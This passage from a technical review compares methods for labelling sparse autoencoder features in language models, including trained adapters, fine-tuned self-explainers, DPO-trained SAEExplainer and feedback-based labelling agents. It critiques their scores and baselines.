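The check is practical for a few features but takes a lot of compute for a whole SAE. Pepper and colleagues estimate that generation scoring in the 70B model took 59 GPU-hours, more than it took to train an adapter for that model. If the five methods they compared on 1,000 features each took about the same compute, selecting descriptions for all 61,000 features of the SAE with one method would take roughly 700 GPU-hours.

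Choosing by detection score requires stored texts on which the feature is active, and anyone who has those could write an example-based label from them. The advantage of needing nothing but a direction therefore remains only if the user selects by generation score or doesn't select at all.

Nor does one description achieve both of an adapter's scores. Pepper and colleagues choose the candidate for the generation column by generation score and the one for the detection column by detection score, and the two are often different. They list the features in the 70B model for which the choices differ most, including these:

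| Feature | Chosen for | Description (shortened) | Detection F1 | Generation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3890 | Detection | How software systems work | 0.80 | 0% |
| 3890 | Generation | Embedded systems or operating systems | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10243 | Detection | Syntactic formatting in programming languages | 0.95 | 0% |
| 10243 | Generation | SIMD instructions in assembly code | 0.17 | 100% |
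| 4635 | Detection | Rhetorical questions and disbelief | 1.00 | 0% |
| 4635 | Generation | A pun on "chicken" and "egg" | 0.00 | 100% |

(SIMD instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.) In each pair, the description that scores higher on detection is a broad category, and the one that scores higher on generation is much more specific. As with the two labels for the buffer feature, the broad description also covers texts that activate the feature less reliably, which Pepper and colleagues call the feature's periphery, while the narrow one describes its core.

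These are the most extreme cases among 1,000 features, so most pairs will be closer. Still, the pattern fits the role of the bias, which supplies a general category at low scales, while the direction itself supplies something specific at high scales. Among the 20 features with the largest disagreement for each of the two adapters, the description chosen for generation came from the larger scale in 17. Pepper and colleagues see this variation as an advantage because it gives the user descriptions for different purposes. But a user who looks at all six descriptions for feature 4635 will find both rhetorical questions and a pun about eggs, and will need the activations to reconcile them.

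### Feature 41101, and how an adapter can beat its training labels

Goodfire labels feature 41101 "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label shared by 51 features. Texts written from that label activated this feature 2% of the time, compared with 17% for texts written from the best untrained definition.

With a trained adapter, Pepper and colleagues got a good description at each of the same three scales:

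| Scale | Description | Generation score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Event listener and callback function definitions in code" | 100% |
| 2 | "The code that defines a new event handler or callback function" | 98% |
| 3 | Code that defines an event-handling function, typically in a graphical or event-driven program (paraphrased) | 100% |

This feature was not in the adapter's training data. If it had been, the label would have pushed the adapter towards the assistant and the code snippet.

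This example was cherry-picked, but it is not unique. In the Goodfire SAE for the 8B model, Pepper and colleagues found 30 of 4,541 features (0.7%) that no version of the label activated in ten attempts, but that some self-explanation activated in all ten. In Llama Scope, they found 87 of 3,243 (2.7%). Since these cases are rare, most of the adapters' lead in average scores must come from smaller improvements.

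A function trained to reproduce labels can produce better ones, just as regression can with noisy data. Suppose the true values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 2, 4, 6 and 8, but someone records them as 3, 3, 7 and 7, so every record is off by 1. The line through the origin that best fits the records has a slope of 1.93 and predicts 1.9, 3.9, 5.8 and 7.7. Every prediction is closer to the true value than the record is, because a single slope can't fit all four errors.

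A scalar affine adapter has only 4,097 parameters to fit the labels of tens of thousands of features, so it can't memorize that a particular feature has a careless label. It can only learn what helps across many features, which is getting the frozen model to interpret the direction and express it as a label. Knowledge of a feature's subject, such as event handlers, comes from Llama. A full-rank adapter has enough parameters to fit individual labels more closely, including their errors.

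Averaging only removes errors that differ from one label to the next. If the four records had been 3, 5, 7 and 9, each too high by 1, a line with an intercept would have fitted them perfectly and reproduced the error everywhere. The adapter trained on capital letters likewise reproduced a peculiarity that every label shared. The habit of beginning with "The assistant is" survives for the same reason. The more serious risk is bias in the original labelling. If the labeller usually describes the texts with the strongest activations and ignores the rest, an adapter trained on those labels will probably learn to do the same.

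## Fine-tuning a model to name its own features

Two other teams trained the describing model itself, rather than an adapter, to answer with example-based labels. One of them scored its descriptions in two ways, which helps separate what the model learns about features from what it learns about the wording of labels.

### Llama 3.1 8B and Neuronpedia's labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on features from Llama Scope. They replaced a token's embedding with a feature's direction in a question, such as what the vector means at layer 12, and trained the model to answer with the feature's Neuronpedia label. Training works as it does for an adapter, except that the optimiser adjusts the model's own weights. The fine-tuned copy, called the explainer, describes the features of the target, which is an unmodified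 copy of Llama.

The team held out 50 features from each of 31 layers, 1,550 in total. For comparison, they ran untrained self-explanation with the prompt of Kharlapenko and colleagues at five scales (1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 times the vector). They counted only the best of the five answers, so the untrained scores are an upper bound. They also tried a lookup without a language model, which finds the training feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the held-out feature's and copies its label.

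| Description | Judge | Simulator, SAE features | Simulator, full activations | Simulator, activation differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained explainer | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Nearest labelled feature, any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest labelled feature, same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's label | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

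The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rates from 1 to 5 how well each description matches the Neuronpedia label. Li and colleagues convert the ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and multiply the average by 100. The score of 76.2 therefore includes partial credit and is not the percentage of features that the explainer got right. In one example given to the judge, a description about dogs and cats gets a 2, which converts to 0.25, when the label is about farm animals.

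To check the judge, a person compared 100 pairs of descriptions and recorded which one matched its label better, or that they were equally good. The judge's ratings agreed with the person's choice in 64 cases and favored the other description in three. In the other 33, either the person or the judge, but not both, rated the two descriptions as equal.

### Content and wording

Training adds 36 points to the judge's score but only 9 to the simulator score. The judge compares a description with one particular label, so a description scores higher if it matches that label's wording, emphasis and level of generality, while the simulator score doesn't use the label.

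A hypothetical feature for rivers might have the label "references to rivers and waterways". An untrained model might define it as "a large natural stream of water", while a trained one might write "mentions of rivers". The judge would probably rate the trained model's answer higher. But the simulator would predict activity on "Thames" and "tributary" from either description, so the two could get almost the same simulator score.

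The two gaps are hard to compare because neither score has a known baseline, such as the score that descriptions of random other features would get. The untrained answers reach 84% of the labels' simulator score, but if the baseline is fairly high, that percentage makes the untrained method look better than it is.

The lookup gives better evidence that wording matters. It always returns a Neuronpedia label, so the style is right even when the label belongs to a quite different feature. These labels get a higher judge score than the untrained model's definitions (58.5 to 40.1) but a lower simulator score (33.7 to 36.4). The definitions' small lead on the simulator score may be partly or wholly due to counting only the best of five. Still, the trained explainer outscores both the lookup and the untrained model on both measures, so it must have learned something about the features as well as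 the style of the labels.

The explainer's simulator score is slightly higher than the labels', at 45.1 to 43.3, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. One possible reason is the averaging of errors described earlier for adapters. A less flattering one is that the simulator may work best with the typical label wording that the explainer has learned to produce, because Li and colleagues trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels.

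Some of the labels are certainly wrong. Neuronpedia describes one feature as technical terms for computational processes, but the feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described the feature as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the judge gave this description a score of zero because it disagreed with the label.

Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of them to poor labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features active on less than 0.001% of tokens, and counted only the remaining 27% or so as failures of the explainer. This count is generous to the explainer, since a wrong description of a rare feature is still wrong. Including the rare features raises the explainer's share to about 45%.

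### Full activations and activation differences

A full activation is the whole residual stream at one token, where dozens of features may be active at once. Li and colleagues took full activations from web texts and injected them into the explainer, which was trained only on single SAE features. These vectors have no labels, so only the simulator score applies. Computing that score requires a measure of how active an arbitrary vector v is at a token, and the team used the dot product of v with the residual stream there. With the toy vectors from earlier, the dot product is (0.6, 0.8) · (1.2, 1.6) = 2.

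The trained explainer scores 49.7 on full activations, compared with 43.3 for the untrained method at its best scale. Fine-tuning on SAE features therefore helps the model explain vectors outside the dictionary, though the untrained method was already fairly close.

An activation difference comes from two prompts that differ in one detail, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". Subtracting one activation from the other at the same position leaves the effect of the change. The result is like a steering vector, but made from a single pair of prompts instead of an average over many. On these differences, the trained explainer scores 32.0 and the untrained method 21.0. But the lookup scores 28.6 when restricted to features from the same layer, so copying the label of a similar feature achieves most of what the explainer does.

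The researcher knows how the two prompts differ, but the simulator score does not use that information. It measures whether the description predicts which tokens align with the vector. A description such as "European cities" might score quite well without mentioning that the difference was between Paris and Rome.

For SAE features, the lookup works better when it can search all layers (58.5 against 53.9). The explainer also makes little use of the layer number in its prompt. When Li and colleagues removed or falsified the number, about three quarters of the first ten tokens of its descriptions stayed the same. Both results fit Pepper and colleagues' success in training a single adapter for all layers, and they help explain why injecting a late layer's direction at the embedding layer works.

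### Gemma 3 and the amount of training data

Meng and colleagues' main model is Gemma 3 27B, with features from layer 16. They inject the direction at layer 16, freeze the embeddings and all layers through that one, and train the 45 later layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Freezing the early layers keeps the residual stream at layer 16 the same as when the SAE learned its dictionary, so the direction retains its meaning.

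The prompt tells the model that an intervention will be injected into its hidden states, and its closing words are "The target concept is:". The direction goes into the last four tokens of the prompt, which are formatting tokens around the start of the model's turn.

The team also filtered the labels. They inspected 200 features from layer 31 by hand, and only 23 (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. For the training set, they had another language model, Qwen3 30B, rate how consistent each feature's top examples were and how specific its label was. They kept a feature only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 on both ratings and its label fit at least seven of eight examples.

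The measure is reference agreement, for which Qwen3 30B classifies each description as matching the reference or not. The two match if either concept includes the other or if they have a strong direct association, so "morning coffee" would match "coffee".

| Features in training | Agreement, general test set | Agreement, low-numbered features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% |
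| 3,000 | 38.4% | 76.0% |
| 6,000 | 41.8% | 76.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% |
| 24,000 | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% |

The general test set has 1,000 features that passed the same filter as the training data. The other test set has 200 features that passed a stricter filter and come from the beginning of the dictionary, which these SAEs are trained to prioritize in reconstruction.

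Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,500 features, less than 1% of the SAE's 262,000. Doubling the data five times from there adds 16 points on the general test set. Training on 1,500 features can't teach the model much about the particular directions in the dictionary. It more likely teaches the model how to respond to the unusual prompt and what a label looks like, and the model probably already has most of what it needs to interpret the direction.

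Li and colleagues found a similar curve. Trained on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of their data, their explainer reached about 54 points, which is 71% of its final judge score. That is close to the lookup's score of 58.5 with the full training set. With the smaller set, the lookup reached only 55% of its final score, because it can only describe features similar to those it has stored.

Meng and colleagues report no such lookup for their own features, so we can't tell how many of the matches come from test features that are nearly identical to one of the 48,000 training features. The 52.3% also covers only features with coherent examples and a good label. The model will still produce a fluent phrase for the rest of the dictionary, but the agreement score doesn't measure how often that phrase is right.

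### Two scores for untrained models

The two experiments' scores for untrained self-explanation, 40.1 in Llama and 1.6% in the much larger Gemma, are not directly comparable. The first is an average of graded ratings, and the second is the percentage of descriptions that a yes-or-no judge accepted. Five descriptions rated 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4 would average 40 on the scale of Li and colleagues, although none of them fully matches its label. A yes-or-no judge might accept two of the five, or none.

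The untrained models also had very different chances of success. Llama was asked for the meaning of a word, with the vector in that word's position, and was scored on the best of five scales. Gemma got one attempt, at α = 0.2, with the vector spread over formatting tokens at layer 16. Its prompt doesn't specify which word to define and mentions interventions and hidden states, which an untrained model could easily mistake for the subject. Meng and colleagues designed this set-up for a model that would be trained on it.

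Kharlapenko and colleagues found 51% agreement for the far smaller Gemma 2B, using filtered features and 32 answers per feature. That result isn't comparable either, but it makes it very unlikely that 1.6% is the best an untrained Gemma can do. The 1.6% figure is useful as the starting point of the training curve. Part of the rise to 36.4% then comes from overcoming an unfamiliar prompt, and a better prompt might have achieved that part without any training.

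### A flat table of injection scales

Choosing the scale caused most of the untrained method's problems, but this difficulty seems to disappear in Meng and colleagues' results. Their α is the relative scale introduced earlier, so every feature is injected with the same length relative to the residual stream. The last column of the table below, which is not from their paper, gives the angle by which the injection turns the residual stream if the feature's direction is at right angles to the stream and the stream has average length.

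| α | Agreement, general test set | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 50.6% | 6° |
| 0.2 | 52.3% | 11° |
| 0.3 | 52.8% | 17° |
| 0.6 | 53.6% | 31° |
| 1.0 | 52.7% | 45° |

Agreement varies by only three points between α = 0.1 and α = 1.0, so the choice of α within this range hardly matters when training such a model. But each row is a separate model, which Meng and colleagues trained and tested at the same α. The later layers had 48,000 examples from which to learn how strong the signal would be, and they could learn to amplify a weak one. The table doesn't show what happens when a model trained at 0.2 is tested at 0.6. With the trained adapter of Pepper and colleagues, the scale at test time still mattered.

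The table also stops at a scale of 1.0, where the injected vector is about as long as the residual stream vector. The generic definitions that Kharlapenko and colleagues saw at high scales may come from much longer vectors.

At 0.01, the direction hardly changes the next layer's input, and training can't fully make up for that. Rounding may add to the problem. The models use a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so an addition of 1% to the stream is rounded very coarsely. With these obstacles, 18.9% is surprisingly high.

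Other changes made little difference. The team tried four other wordings of the prompt, three other choices of tokens to inject, and a version that fades out the original stream as it adds the direction. Agreement on the general test set stayed between 51% and 54%. Here too they retrained the model for every variant, so these results don't show that a user can reword the prompt of a finished model.

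### Features from other SAEs and other models

Meng and colleagues tested their main model, without further training, on features from a smaller SAE, with 65,000 entries, for the same layer of Gemma 3 27B. Agreement on the general test set was 64.4%, compared with 52.3% for the SAE used in training. On low-numbered features, it was 56.5%, compared with 80.5%. The test sets contain different features, so neither comparison shows whether switching SAEs reduced agreement. A model trained on the smaller SAE's own labels would have provided a baseline. Two SAEs for the same layer are also likely to contain many of the same directions, so this is a mild form of transfer.

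Features from a different model need a translation, since their vectors have different lengths and different coordinates. The team fed the same ordinary web text to two models of different sizes and trained a matrix W and a bias b to predict the larger model's residual stream y from the smaller model's x at the same token:

A(x) = Wx + b

The method uses no feature labels. It translates a direction v to Wv alone, because adding v to the input changes the output by that amount: A(x + v) − A(x) = Wv. Unlike the adapter that Pepper and colleagues trained, this one maps between two models, and its bias does not affect the descriptions.

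| Features from | Described by | Agreement, general test set | Agreement, low-numbered features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | Trained 1B model | 17.6% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | Trained 27B model | 18.2% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | Trained 4B model | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | Trained 27B model | 32.8% | 49.0% |

Meng and colleagues say that the 27B model improves on the 1B model, but on the general test set the difference is six features in 1,000. They also used the low-numbered features to decide when to stop training the adapter, so those scores are slightly inflated. The method is still useful because it describes a new model's features without labels for them.

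The 1B result also bears on why agreement rises so steeply with model size. If the 1B model did badly only because it is poor at putting directions into words, the 27B model should have done much better with the same features. It did not, so either the translation loses a lot of information or the small model's features are harder to describe.

### When another model does the explaining

Li and colleagues accept that fine-tuning makes the explainer a different model from the target. They use "self-explaining" in a looser sense because they consider explaining a fixed pretrained model more useful than requiring the explainer and target to be identical. They also measured how much it matters that the explainer is trained from the target model, by training other models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B.

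| Explainer | Judge | Simulator, SAE features | Simulator, full activations | Simulator, activation differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prepared translation | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
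| Llama 3.1 70B, random translation | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own internals, meaning that it can learn to explain them better than other models can, even larger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also counts the advantage of explainers built from the target model as evidence for this view, though less direct. The review interprets this advantage to mean that the target already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its own activations.

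The table supports a more modest reading, which is that the good explainers share a set of coordinates. Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, explains Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 does. Qwen and the 70B model receive each direction through a learned matrix that starts out random, while the others need no matrix. When the team trained the 70B model's matrix beforehand to match the two models' activations on ordinary text, the 70B model's score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, and its judge score came within about two points of the target's. The 70B model itself was the same in both cases, so a large part of its original deficit came from the matrix.

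In a smaller replication with Gemma 2 9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version of the model got a judge score of 57.1, compared with 43.5 for the target itself and 34.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. A model related to the target can therefore explain the target's features better than the target can, if it follows instructions better.

A test without vectors avoids the problem of coordinates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports training Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each model learned from data about itself and, separately, from data about the other. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is what one would expect if the advantage in the feature experiments comes mainly from shared coordinates, though predicting answers is a different task from describing features, and earlier results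 on privileged access are mixed.

Even a real advantage would not be introspection in a strong sense. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that everything a language model does is a computation on its hidden states, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. They require evidence that the model represents facts about its own states, which accurate reports alone can't provide, so by their standard a fine-tuned explainer is only translating vectors into labels.

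Someone who only wants labels for an SAE loses little by using a model fine-tuned to translate directions into words. Fine-tuning is more of a problem if the question is how the original model interprets a direction. A good description from the original model is evidence that its later layers can already turn the direction into words, but after fine-tuning, the same description may depend on associations learned from labels. Freezing the early layers, as Meng and colleagues do, preserves the direction's place in the residual stream but not how it is used by the later layers, which produce the description.

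An explainer may also come to describe itself instead of its target. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and found that the explanations were often more faithful to the trained model's own current behaviour than to the target's. This happened only while the two models remained similar enough, as a lightly fine-tuned copy and its original could well be. The result concerns predictions, so it may not carry over to SAE features. A researcher can check a description of what activates a feature against the target's own activations. To check a description of what the feature does to the output, a researcher could add the same direction to both models as they generate text, and see whether the texts change in the same way.

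## An explainer trained on activation scores, against labels by GPT-5 and Claude

Training a model to reproduce existing labels gives it no signal about which labels are wrong. He and colleagues therefore add a second kind of training to SAEExplainer. The explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, another language model writes texts from each, and the feature's activation on those texts determines which description the explainer is trained to prefer. Its descriptions mostly score higher than labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from example texts. But GPT-5 and Claude received no feedback on their labels, and other experiments suggest that such feedback would have improved those labels a great deal.

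### From labels to preferences

Training starts with labels, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues. He and colleagues fine-tune the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 features from one layer, using Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, as the answers. The injected direction has the same length as the placeholder's vector, so nobody has to choose an injection scale.

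The second kind of training uses another 5,000 features and has four steps for each:

1. The explainer writes six descriptions, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A separate language model, which has only the description, writes four short texts from each one.
3. The team runs the texts through the target model and the SAE. A description's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
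4. The description with the highest score becomes the preferred one. The rejected one is the best of those that score at least 15% lower.

If the six scores are 20, 18, 16, 9, 4 and 0, the description scoring 20 is preferred and the one scoring 16 is rejected. He and colleagues deliberately choose a rejected description that scores fairly close to the preferred one, to make the distinction harder to learn. They call the rejected descriptions plausible but non-activating, but under this rule one can activate the feature up to 85% as strongly as the preferred description. They drop a feature if its best description scores too low, or if the lowest score is within 10% of the highest.

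Because the score is the highest of four activations, one lucky text can decide it. Suppose the texts from one description activate the feature at 20, 0, 0 and 0, and those from another at 16, 16, 15 and 14. The first description scores higher, even though only one of its texts activated the feature and all four from the second did. Over thousands of features such accidents should partly cancel out, but an average of the four activations would have been a steadier reward.

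### Direct preference optimisation

The pairs then go into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on choices between two answers. For one pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred description and y₋ the rejected one. The explainer assigns them probabilities p(y₊) and p(y₋), and p₀ gives the probabilities from a frozen copy of the explainer saved before the round. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which is 0.1 in the first round, sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in p.

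At the start, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred description and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. If it doubles both, the loss stays at 0.693. Dividing by p₀ keeps the loss from rewarding a preference the explainer already had. The activation scores don't appear in the formula, so a win by 15% counts as much as a win over a description that never activated the feature.

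In the second round, the improved explainer writes six new descriptions for each feature, usually for the same 5,000 features, and serves as the new frozen copy. The whole process takes nine to eleven hours on one A100 GPU for the 8B and 9B models, mostly to build the pairs. After that, the explainer describes a feature in one short generation, without using texts or choosing among candidates.

### Naval ships and superscripts

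Feature 9386 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B shows how a description can change during training. Each description is scored on generative accuracy, a stricter version of the generation score. GPT-5.4 mini writes ten sentences from the description, and a sentence counts only if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the top-activating text in Neuronpedia's records.

| Stage | Description (paraphrased) | Generative accuracy |
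| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | Naval ships and their specifications | 0.0 |
| First DPO round | Shipbuilding and naval history, especially ship classes and their fates | 0.8 |
| Second DPO round | Building and commissioning of ships, especially for the Royal Navy, including cancellations and fates | 1.0 |

The first description has the right subject, but a writer who reads it will probably produce sentences about guns and top speeds. The feature seems to respond to a ship's history, from construction to scrapping. It is less clear whether it has anything to do with the Royal Navy. A feature for the ships of all navies would also activate on ten sentences about British ships, so the description could be too narrow and still get a perfect score.

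The first round can also make a description more specific without making it right. For a feature in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer first described HTML tags in general, then the opening tag of a table footnote, and finally the tags for superscript. Only the last description activated the feature, and it did so in all ten sentences.

He and colleagues chose these examples, but their averages also suggest that the feedback matters more than the labels. At layer 15 of Llama, the first DPO round raised the input score by 20.33 points, and the second raised it to 68.00. The explainer trained only on labels must have scored less than 47.67, compared with 49.00 for GPT-4o mini's labels. On this measure, training on the labels brought the explainer roughly to their level, and its whole lead over them came from the feedback.

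### Scores on six layers

For the main comparison, He and colleagues tested 300 unseen features from each of two layers in three models. They took all the example-based labels from Neuronpedia. The table gives generative accuracy in percent.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.03 | 38.87 | 40.00 | 46.13 |
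| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.77 | 49.33 | 49.43 | 54.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.93 | 54.47 | 55.67 | 58.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.87 | 46.70 | 49.67 | 52.33 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.63 | 35.27 | 44.37 | 53.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.17 | 18.60 | 18.80 | 26.63 |

SAEExplainer scores highest on every layer, using a single description per feature. For the two smaller models, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude adds 19 to 22 points, while the explainer leads Claude by only three to six. Comparing the explainer only with the default labels would have greatly exaggerated its advantage, much as comparison with the GPT-3.5 labels of 2024 probably made untrained self-explanation look better than it was. In Gemma 2 27B, the explainer's lead over Claude is larger than Claude's lead over GPT-4o mini.

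The leads in Llama are small enough to raise doubts. At layer 15, He and colleagues report a 5.9-point lead over GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 9.7). That calculation gives GPT-5's labels a score of 52.5, but the main results give them 54.47. With the higher score, the lead is 3.9 points, and an interval of the same width would barely exclude zero. The lead over Claude at that layer is 2.7 points, and an interval of that width would include zero.

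The input and output scores add twelve comparisons, and SAEExplainer wins ten. It loses on input score at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, with 84.33% against 86.33% for both GPT-5 and Claude. It also loses on output score at layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, with 38.33% against 40.00% for GPT-5 and 39.33% for Claude, though all three of these scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing. In two of the ten wins, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 25 of Llama, SAEExplainer beats GPT-5's input score by only one feature in 300.

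He and colleagues also asked three people to read each description and pick which of two similar texts strongly activated the feature, when the other did not activate it. They were right for an average of 43.67 of 50 features with SAEExplainer's descriptions, compared with 40.67 for Claude's, 37.33 for GPT-5's and 31.00 for GPT-4o mini's. This is the best evidence that the explainer's advantage extends beyond generating texts, because the activating texts were real examples. However, its lead over Claude is only three features in 50, which could easily be chance.

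None of these tests included untrained self-explanation, so they don't show how much training adds to the method of Kharlapenko and colleagues. The only other method tested that works from an injected vector was Activation Oracles, models that another team trained to answer open questions about activations. Their generative accuracy was lower than that of GPT-4o mini's labels on all six layers.

### Dart, "Hates" and near-identical labels

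In the examples that He and colleagues present, SAEExplainer tends to identify what strongly activates a feature. GPT-4o mini labelled one feature in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax related to web development, but a sentence about an HTML button did not activate it. SAEExplainer named the programming language Dart, its core library and several terms such as "Zone", "async" and "Future". A sentence containing nearly all of these activated the feature at 135.54, compared with a maximum of 80.59 in Neuronpedia's records. The earlier sentence with three "Hates" titles also far exceeded its feature's recorded maximum.

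He and colleagues see these high activations as confirmation that their method goes beyond what can be learned from the example texts. A simpler explanation is that the sentences contain more triggers than ordinary text. Few real sentences mention three films about hating something. The high activation shows that the description includes a trigger, but not which part matters. Finding out whether the feature depends on film titles would require testing a sentence such as "She hates Mondays", and for the Dart feature, a sentence about Dart without "Zone" or "Future".

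SAEExplainer also gives dissimilar features more distinct descriptions than GPT-4o mini or Claude does. He et al. compared all pairs of 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama, took the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder directions, and counted how many were also among the 10% with the most similar descriptions. If descriptions were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10%. It was 15.92% for GPT-4o mini, 6.66% for Claude and 3.74% for SAEExplainer. In one such pair, GPT-4o mini described both features as technical terms related to some kind of development, while SAEExplainer described one as HTML and CSS styling and the other as code that fills and migrates databases.

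This test favours SAEExplainer because its input is the decoder direction. Two very different directions will tend to produce different descriptions, even if both are wrong. GPT-4o mini and Claude see only texts, so the direction does not directly affect their wording.

### What the reward favours

Generative accuracy is also close to what the explainer trained on. In both cases, a language model writes sentences of 15 to 30 words from a description, and the feature's activation determines the score. He and colleagues used different prompts for training and testing, so the explainer can't have adapted to the test's exact wording. But it may have learned to do things that help any writer produce activating sentences, such as naming the trigger word. The input score also tends to favor such descriptions, since its prompt instructs the writer to use the description's words and take them literally.

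He and colleagues found that increasing the number of candidates per feature from two to six and then to ten raised generative accuracy but lowered the output score. They suggest that with more candidates, the winning description is more likely to be narrow and strongly activating, and to capture less of the feature's broader meaning. They kept six as a compromise.

Even a good description can get a low generation score, because some features don't respond to everything they seem to represent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested 1,347 features of a very large SAE for Gemma 2 2B, all of which had scored well on interpretability. GPT-4.1 mini was given each feature's activating texts, without a description, and wrote ten similar ones. For 82 features, at most half of the new texts activated the feature, and for 23 of those, at most a fifth did.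 The failures weren't due to poor texts, since human judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

However, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatically written descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think those descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise. This supports the concern that motivated SAEExplainer, that ordinary labels are often too broad, but it doesn't show that the narrowest activating description is the best one.

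### Giving example-based labels the same feedback

GPT-5 and Claude wrote their labels in one pass, so the comparison changes both the source of the description and whether it was tested. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the testing. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses about the feature. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, receives the feature's activation on that sentence, and accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis. After several rounds, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

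The one-pass label for a feature in Qwen3 4B was English negative contractions with "n't". In tests, the feature did not activate on "won't" or "don't", and the final description mentions only "can't". For a feature about locks in program code, the agent checked that text about turning a door lock did not activate it.

The baseline was a label that GPT-5 wrote from the same kind of examples without testing it. Han and colleagues introduced the generative accuracy measure that SAEExplainer's evaluation uses, with a threshold of half the maximum activation. They also report a simulator score. The table averages their results over four layers of each model.

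| Target model | Generative accuracy, one pass | Generative accuracy, with feedback | Simulator, one pass | Simulator, with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 72% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 64% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 17% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Feedback adds an average of 28 points of generative accuracy, while SAEExplainer leads GPT-5's one-pass labels by an average of eight. If feedback helped GPT-5 even half as much on the features that He and colleagues tested, its labels would be more accurate than SAEExplainer's descriptions. This estimate is rough because the models and SAEs differ and Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer. He and colleagues could have settled the question by including the agent as a baseline. They took their main measure from the agent's paper, and the two teams share an author.

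The simulator score rises much less, from 0.64 to 0.71 on average. Like SAEExplainer, the agent gets feedback from texts written to activate the feature, so some of its gain in generative accuracy probably comes from practice at the same task.

A score that also tests texts just outside the description avoids part of this problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, have a language model write texts that should activate the feature and closely related ones that should not. If a share A of the first kind activates the feature and a share B of the second kind stays inactive, the score is

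S = 2AB / (A + B)

A description that is too narrow does badly on B. If the ship feature responds to all navies, for example, a text about the commissioning of an American destroyer would count against the description that singles out the Royal Navy.

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, feedback raised this score from 82.1 to 91.4 for labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples, and both A and B improved. The SAGE agent scored 78.3, below the new agent's labels before any feedback, so the lead over SAGE can't come from feedback alone. The measured gain from feedback is probably somewhat too high, because the agent uses its scores to decide which round's description to keep.

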